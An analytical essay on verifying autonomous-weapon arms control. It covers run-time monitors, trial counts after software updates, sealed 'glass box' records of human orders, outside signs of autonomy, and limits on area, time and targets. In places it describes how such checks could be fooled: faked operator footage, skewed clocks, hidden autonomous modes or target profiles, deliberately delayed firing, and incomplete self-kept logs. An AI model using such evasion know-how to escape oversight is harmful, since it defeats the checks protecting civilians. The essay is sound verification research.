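A run-time monitor is a separate program that watches the robot while it operates and can stop it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in driverless cars: one channel proposes an action, a second approves or rejects it, and a third takes over with the least risky alternative. In the tracked robot, the alternative would be to hold fire and call an operator. If the owner had no certificate for snow, the monitor could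 block all attacks in snow, and inspectors would not have to check how each update changed the robot's performance there.

Monitors are best at detecting conditions that a sensor can measure, such as darkness, smoke or a blocked lens. In the space-debris project, the monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose. A monitor is much less likely to detect that a man is surrendering in a way nobody tested, because it would have to recognise the gesture that the main software had missed.

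A second channel that looks for surrenders with a thermal camera would greatly reduce the testing if the two channels failed independently. Inspectors could then show a miss rate of one in 50 for one channel and one in 20 for the other, or one in 1,000 together, with about 210 clean trials, though with somewhat less confidence than 3,000 trials would give. But, like the classifier and the weapon detector, the channels may make the same mistakes, so inspectors would have to run the 3,000 trials on both together. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the same principle to safeguards in general, requiring the evidence that a safeguard works to meet the same standard as the claim the safeguard protects.

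Armies may also dislike a robot that stops whenever conditions are unfamiliar. Sofia and colleagues point out that inaction can make a military mission fail, and want systems that can adjust during operation how much risk they accept. An owner could use this to loosen the monitor mid-battle. Inspectors would have to include the permitted range in the certified settings and run their trials at its loosest end.

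In a staged release, the owner installs a new version on a few robots first and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which early safe operation justifies each further step. Putting the update on ten of the 200 robots would limit the harm from a bad one but provide little evidence about surrender. If each robot met one surrender a month, even the whole fleet would take 15 months to meet 3,000, and those would be spread over many conditions.

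The records would also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad show that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The robot's log would have to distinguish shooting at a surrendering man from failing to shoot at a lawful target. Somebody would also have to find out afterwards whether the man had been surrendering, which is difficult if he is dead and the only evidence is the robot's camera footage.

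### Continuous assurance in 2025 and 2026

Recent work combines these methods under the name "continuous assurance", keeping the case for a system's safety up to date as the system changes. *R-BED* divides the job into reviews at fixed dates, constant monitoring, scheduled attempts to defeat the safeguards, and reassessment after particular events, so that nobody has to rerun every test all the time. The scheme is a proposal, and its intervals and thresholds are illustrative. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes working software that updates a robot's safety argument whenever a specification or proof result changes, and demonstrates the software for the design stage of a nuclear inspection robot.

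Efforts to reduce re-testing for military systems are mostly still at the planning stage. Sofia and colleagues argue that a force that recertifies everything after each patch cannot keep up with weekly updates, and propose re-examining only the arguments that a change affects. They rate most of their institute's tools as proven in civilian settings, and plan to demonstrate this incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested the Pentagon's software-buying rules against scenarios that included a targeting system. It found that the rules set no clear triggers for retraining or renewed authorisation, and that staff might treat important model changes as ordinary updates. None of this work estimates how many trials an armed robot could safely skip.

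### Which savings outsiders could use

A developer can use all of these methods, because it has the code, the recordings and the engineers who made the change. Inspectors could most easily take part in the proof, because the owner could show them a small governor without revealing how the robot recognises people, and they could run the model checker themselves. Some of the coded rules of engagement may be secret, but the owner could disclose the ones that implement the law of war and prove that the secret ones can only add restrictions.

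Outside inspectors can also test monitors without the code, by driving the robot into artificial snow and checking whether it refuses to fire. Regression tests need more cooperation, since inspectors would have to record scenes with the robot's own sensors and replay them on a computer that both sides trust. The owner's existing recordings would be a poor substitute, because the owner could leave out encounters that went badly. Staged release would help inspectors only if the robots kept logs that the owner could not edit.

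Inspectors would find it hardest to use the largest reduction in trials, which comes from re-testing only the combinations an update affects. To accept that an update affects only four of the 40 combinations, they must know what changed and when the changed code runs, and they cannot learn that from hashes alone. If the owner keeps the code secret, they would have to treat all 40 combinations as changed and ask for 120,000 trials instead of 12,000.

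## Checking human control and limits on use instead of the machine's judgement

A treaty could avoid these trials by not relying on the robot's judgement. It could require a person to order every attack, or let the robot attack on its own only within narrow limits of place, time and target. Inspectors would then check whether a person gave the order, or whether the robot stayed within its limits, and most software updates would affect neither.

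Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues for checking human control because inspectors can hardly prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. But a state can keep evidence that a person ordered a particular attack, and a state that complies has a reason to produce it.

### One attack under the Gubrud–Altmann scheme

Gubrud and Altmann worked out how to collect such evidence in 2013, and Altmann restated the scheme in 2024. Under their scheme, armed forces could keep remotely operated weapons, but a person would have to select each target and order each attack. States would register every such weapon with a treaty body. Each weapon and each operator's console would carry a "glass box", a recorder with public hardware and software, so that both sides know what it does.

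Suppose the owner of the tracked robot stops using its autonomous mode and puts an operator in charge, and then a man with a rifle appears on a balcony.

1. **Identification.** The operator and the responsible commander have already unlocked the robot with physical keys that carry their personal codes.
2. **The order.** The operator marks the man on the screen and presses the trigger at 14:03:12.0. The console saves the video and data in front of the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The army keeps this record.
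3. **The seal.** The console's glass box stores a hash of the record with the time of the order, and sends both to the robot.
4. **The shot.** The robot fires at 14:03:12.3. Its own glass box stores the time of the shot, a hash of the robot's data, and the code that arrives from the console.
5. **Collection.** In May, inspectors visit the base, check that the glass boxes work and download the hashes and times. They see no video.
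6. **Comparison.** In October, a neighbouring state alleges that the robot acted alone. The treaty body asks for the March record, computes its hash and compares it with the one from May.

By October the footage should be of little use to an enemy. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. The treaty body could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. At the common length of 256 bits, the hashes for a million orders would fill only about 32 megabytes.

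### What matching records prove

If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it. If the order came before the shot, it could have caused the shot, and the console's code on the robot shows that the console and robot were in contact. Inspectors can compare the times for every shot by a registered weapon without opening any records, so a shot with no order would show up in May, before anyone complained.

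The comparison depends on accurate clocks, because only 0.3 seconds separate the order from the shot. If the robot's clock ran half a second slow, the robot would appear to have fired before the order. If the clock ran half a second fast, the robot could fire on its own at 14:03:11.8, a program could send a false order 0.2 seconds later, and the recorded times would still show the order coming first. Jamming could stop the console's code from reaching the robot just after the order got through, so one missing code does not prove a violation.

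The records are weaker evidence of who gave a command, which Gubrud and Altmann concede is difficult to prove. A program could send the trigger signal while the camera films somebody pretending to work the controls, and the hash would protect that false record from undetected changes just as it would a true one. Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

A genuine order can also be bad. If the man on the balcony had dropped his rifle and raised his hands before the operator pressed the trigger, the hashes would match but the attack would still be unlawful. Inspectors could at least review what the operator saw and ask lawyers to assess the decision. They could also notice if an operator had approved 40 targets after spending only one second on each.

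Gubrud and Altmann want the treaty to rule out such rubber-stamping. The commander would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's target recognition. Gubrud and Altmann complain that the Pentagon's directive leaves it unclear whether an operator must pick out the target on the screen or can just say "go". Their own standard is clear, but the United States is unlikely to accept it because it would stop commanders from relying on targeting software such as Maven.

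Unregistered weapons are a bigger gap, because a robot that the treaty body has never heard of sends it no codes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than weapons, proves the general point that signatures and hashes can show that nobody has changed a log's entries, but can't show that the log is complete, because leaving out an action does not disturb the other entries. One authentic record can therefore prove a violation, but proving compliance requires independent records that would have captured any violation. The paper cites an experiment in which a hash chain over a log kept by an agent's own software caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all of them.

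The glass box on the robot could serve as an outside log if it detected shots itself, for example by sensing the gun's recoil. Gubrud and Altmann would also let it rely on a signal from the weapon, but that would be a mistake because altered software could withhold the signal.

Drones that blow up on impact destroy their glass boxes. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. But then all the evidence would come from the owner's side. Altmann also expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks. That is plausible for a large drone that flies for years, but less so for a small one that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. Russia and Ukraine have deployed these small drones in huge numbers.

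### Which updates would matter

Inspectors would not have to repeat the check after the usual updates to the robot's vision. The owner could retrain the person detector every week, add pictures of new uniforms or change a certainty threshold, and inspectors could still establish whether an order came before each shot without staging any surrenders.

They would have to look again at an update that changed how the system records, fires or informs the operator:

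- New recording software might hash only part of the video, or set the clock differently.
- New firing software might let one press of the trigger authorise attacks on several people, or let the robot switch to another target after the order.
- A new display might draw a red frame around everyone the software classes as a fighter. The record would still prove that a person gave the order, but the quality of the decision would depend on the detector again.

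Inspectors could test the first two changes on a workbench by giving orders and checking that each one produced a single shot at the marked target and a correct entry in both glass boxes. Both changes use ordinary code with few possible states, so a few dozen tests and a comparison of hashes would probably find an honest mistake, but they would not rule out a hidden autonomous mode. The red frames are harder to check, because someone would have to study how operators behave when they see them.

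The treaty would also have to define how specific an order must be and how long it remains valid. A sealed record could prove that somebody chose the petrol station that the Russian drone hit in Zaporizhzhia, but it would not settle whether choosing the station counted as choosing the target.

### Signs of autonomy from outside

The record scheme needs the owner's cooperation. Kallenborn, a drone researcher at King's College London, proposed in 2025 looking for signs of autonomy that outsiders can observe during or after an attack.

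Reaction speed is one sign of whether a human controls a robot's fire. If the robot fires a tenth of a second after a man steps round a corner, a remote operator probably had no time to see him and respond, although the operator may have been following him through another drone's camera. An owner could also hide the robot's autonomy by programming it to wait two seconds before each shot. The robot would lose some of the advantage of autonomy but could still fight without a radio link or an operator.

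The number of drones is another sign, because hundreds that change course together when one meets an obstacle are unlikely to have a pilot each. Drones that only fly in formation may be following preprogrammed routes, which few people want to ban. Altmann would use similar observations to decide which records to request, for instance when a swarm splits into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control.

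Captured drones can give firmer evidence, unless encryption or a self-destruct charge prevents investigators from examining it. According to Kallenborn, a drone that cannot receive remote commands probably operated autonomously. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no commands either, so investigators would also have to find software that selects targets. He adds that finding an AI chip proves little, but finding none is strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously. The inference from a missing chip holds for drones that recognise people or vehicles by camera, but a weapon that homes in on radar signals can select its own target without one.

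A case from Libya shows how inconclusive outside evidence can be. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) still notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack. Kallenborn expects his approach to discourage the most blatant violations rather than prevent them all.

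### Could sealed records test a robot's discrimination?

If a state kept its autonomous robots, it could seal records of their decisions in the same way. Each record would hold the camera images, the software's classification of the person, the certainty of that classification and the hash of the software version in use. Inspectors could then see how each version had behaved in real encounters, which no test range can fully imitate.

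Security chips could link each decision to the software version that made it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes chips that sign a certificate for every output, and reports that a limited form already exists. The chips might also prevent the owner from suppressing a certificate. But the same report lists making them tamper-proof as a major technical challenge, and a certificate is lost if the robot burns before anyone retrieves the record.

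The Gubrud–Altmann scheme records attacks, which is enough to check human control. Calculating a failure rate would also require records of the surrenders the robot respected or failed to detect, so the robots would have to save recordings of their whole patrols. Even then, if each of 200 robots met one surrender a month, a month without failures would show only that the current version failed in fewer than about 1.5% of surrenders.

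A few missing records can make the result worthless. Suppose inspectors receive 3,000 records of surrenders, all from comparable conditions, and none shows a wrongful attack. That would support a limit of 1 wrongful attack per 1,000 surrenders. But if another 30 records are missing and all 30 were wrongful attacks, the true rate was about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the result when even 1% of the records are missing, unless they know why.

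Selective loss can also make an update look safer than it is. Suppose the old and new versions each wrongly attack six people in 600 encounters. If the owner loses the records of three of the new version's wrongful attacks, the failure rate appears to fall from 1% to about 0.5%. This can happen without cheating, because a robot that opens fire gives away its position, so the enemy may be more likely to destroy it and its records.

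Inspectors could count every missing record as a wrongful attack. That would give the owner a strong reason to preserve records, but an army that lost robots in battle could hardly ever pass inspection. The records would be more useful for finding failures than for certifying success. An authentic recording of the robot shooting a man with raised hands would disprove a claim that it never shoots people with raised hands, and inspectors could replay the scene to test every later version. But they might receive the recording a year late, after the owner had released a dozen newer versions.

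### Limits on place, time and target

A treaty could instead let robots choose targets but restrict where and how armies use them. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, distinguishes limits on where a weapon operates, what operations it takes part in and which of its capabilities armies may use. These limits apply to a weapon's use, so inspectors do not have to decide what kind of machine it is. Alwardt warns that nobody has a proven way to verify compliance, and cites Gubrud and Altmann's scheme as an initial idea.

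The political scientist Armin Krishnan proposed a list of limits in 2009. He thought that states would not agree to ban autonomous weapons and that checking a ban would require too much access to their software. His list would:

- confine attacks to a "kill box", an area marked out by coordinates after reconnaissance has confirmed that it contains only military targets
- keep autonomous weapons away from civilians
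- limit their range and firepower
- fit a safety switch that disables a weapon after a set time or if it permanently loses contact
- prohibit software that evolves or learns by itself

Altmann would rather have these limits than none, but he doubts that armies would find them attractive. To keep a kill box free of civilians, somebody might have to watch it on live video throughout the attack, because refugees could walk in at any moment. If a person is watching anyway, the army gains much less from letting the machine decide.

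He also objects that the ban on learning would be hard to define, and that checking whether software can evolve would require even more intrusive access than verifying a ban on autonomous attack, which Krishnan had dismissed because of the access it would need. The objection is strong against a rule that software must be unable to learn, but much weaker against a rule that freezes the weights between authorised updates. Inspectors can check that the weights are unchanged with hashes, though they would also have to make sure that the robot was not storing what it had learned elsewhere in its memory. Krishnan later signed a 2010 statement by experts in Berlin that called for a ban on autonomous attack.

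The proposals in the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper overlap with Krishnan's list. The ICRC would limit the area, duration and number of strikes, allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and require supervision and a way to switch them off. Weapons that cannot be switched off in time would have to destroy or neutralise themselves. The ICRC also considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if learning changes how it works after activation.

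Krishnan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) differ mainly on whether a robot may target people. Krishnan's limits would let a robot hunt soldiers inside a kill box, while the ICRC would ban that. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language banning weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. A second clause would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The paper's example of a riskier target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes it.

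Neither clause was in the draft governments were then discussing. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 did limit the scale of an operation, and it said that states should keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against "military objects". But it left the investigation of incidents to each state's internal mechanisms. The final report would not necessarily require a human order for each attack, either. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that it did not read the references to human control as requiring "constant direct human control".

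Outsiders can check some limits much more easily than others. If a robot may attack only inside a certain valley, a crater in the next valley is physical evidence of a violation, and the owner cannot delete it, though investigators would still have to show which weapon made the crater. A six-hour limit on the robot's operation is harder to check, because the owner may be the only one who knows when it was switched on. A sealed record of the activation would help. An update to the vision software would not affect either check, but an update to the navigation or the shut-off timer would mean checking the corresponding limit again.

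Landmines offer a precedent for banning attacks on people. A 1996 protocol was meant to make mines safer through fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Most states decided this was not enough, and in 1997 they agreed on a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The ban is easier to check than the protocol's rules on use, because an inspector who finds a banned mine in a depot doesn't have to assess how carefully the army would have fenced it off.

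A robot's target profile is much harder to see than a mine. The same drone may be able to attack trucks or people, depending on a file. Inspectors could look at the declared target data and place volunteers in front of a disarmed weapon to confirm that it did not select them. They would have to repeat this whenever the target data, weights or sensors changed, and they could not rule out a second, hidden profile. If an attack killed a driver, inspectors could not tell from his death whether the weapon had aimed at him or at his truck.

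A weapon restricted to tanks may still mistake a tractor for one, so the state using it would need to know its error rate. The rule against using it near civilians reduces the danger from such mistakes. It also means that part of the verification is checking whether civilians are nearby, which the state can do by reconnaissance before each operation, whatever software version the weapon runs.

### Comparing the options

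The options place very different burdens on inspectors:

| Option | What inspectors must check | When they must check again | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's moral discrimination | Failure rate in every claimed combination of conditions | After any update that could affect targeting | Rare situations, or different software in the field |
| A human order for each attack | Registration, glass boxes, clocks and a sample of records | On regular visits, and after changes to recording, firing or the display | Unregistered weapons, staged orders |
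| Outside signs of autonomy | Reaction speed, numbers and wreckage | After each suspicious attack | Deliberately slowed reactions, encrypted software |
| Limits on area and duration | Strike sites, position and activation records | After operations, and after changes to navigation or the timer | A false activation time |
| A ban on attacking people | Target profiles and tests with disarmed weapons | After changes to target data, weights or sensors | A hidden target profile |
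| A ban on learning in service | Hashes of the weights before and after sampled patrols | Throughout the weapon's service | Learning stored outside the weights |

Requiring a human order for each attack takes the least work to re-check among the options that cover every attack by a registered weapon. Limits on area have the advantage that the owner doesn't control some of the evidence. The two would work well together, because a strike in a forbidden place could prompt a request for the record. Signs of autonomy that can be observed from outside could also prompt a request, and checking for them is the only option in the table that works against a state that refuses to cooperate.

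### What mandatory human control would give up

A record scheme cannot meet the needs that lead armies to want autonomy. Blanchard points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that an autonomous weapon can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio, stay in places too dangerous for people and make up for a shortage of soldiers. If each robot needed its own operator, 200 tracked robots patrolling day and night would require 600 operators working eight-hour shifts.

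An autonomous robot can also react in a fraction of a second. Altmann accepts that an army facing an equally capable enemy can lose its target, or its own weapon, because of the delay for communication and human thought. He and Gubrud would therefore exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, provided that humans supervise them and they are never used against people. The exemption would not help the tracked robot in a duel with an enemy robot that does not wait for orders. Altmann answers that two forces of such machines could escalate a crisis before anybody could stop them, so both sides would be safer without them.

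The moral objection is that human control might lead to more civilian deaths. TimesLIVE's *Nations meet at UN for 'killer robot' talks as regulation lags* (2025) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. Suppose Arkin is right that robots can behave better than soldiers, and suppose human operators wrongly shoot one surrendering person in 200 while the robot shoots one in 1,000. Over 10,000 surrenders, the operators would kill 50 people and the robot 10, so a rule that left the decision to the operators alone would result in 40 more deaths.

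Nobody has measured either rate. Part of Arkin's argument also applies to remote operators, who can wait because they are in no danger from the man on the balcony. The rule could also let the robot fire only if a person ordered the attack and the robot's ethical governor did not block it. A surrendering person would then die only if both the operator and the governor made a mistake. That could happen no more often than the robot's own mistakes, so at most 10 times in the example. But operators might trust the governor and stop looking carefully. If the governor were much worse than its owner believed, people who surrendered could be less safe than with an attentive operator and no governor.

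Requiring both would still leave the robot unable to fire when it lost contact. An army that expected jamming might then shell the building instead of sending in the robot. If the shell killed the gunman and the family in the cellar, and the robot would have hit only the gunman, the requirement for human control would have led to the family's deaths, even though a person ordered the shelling.
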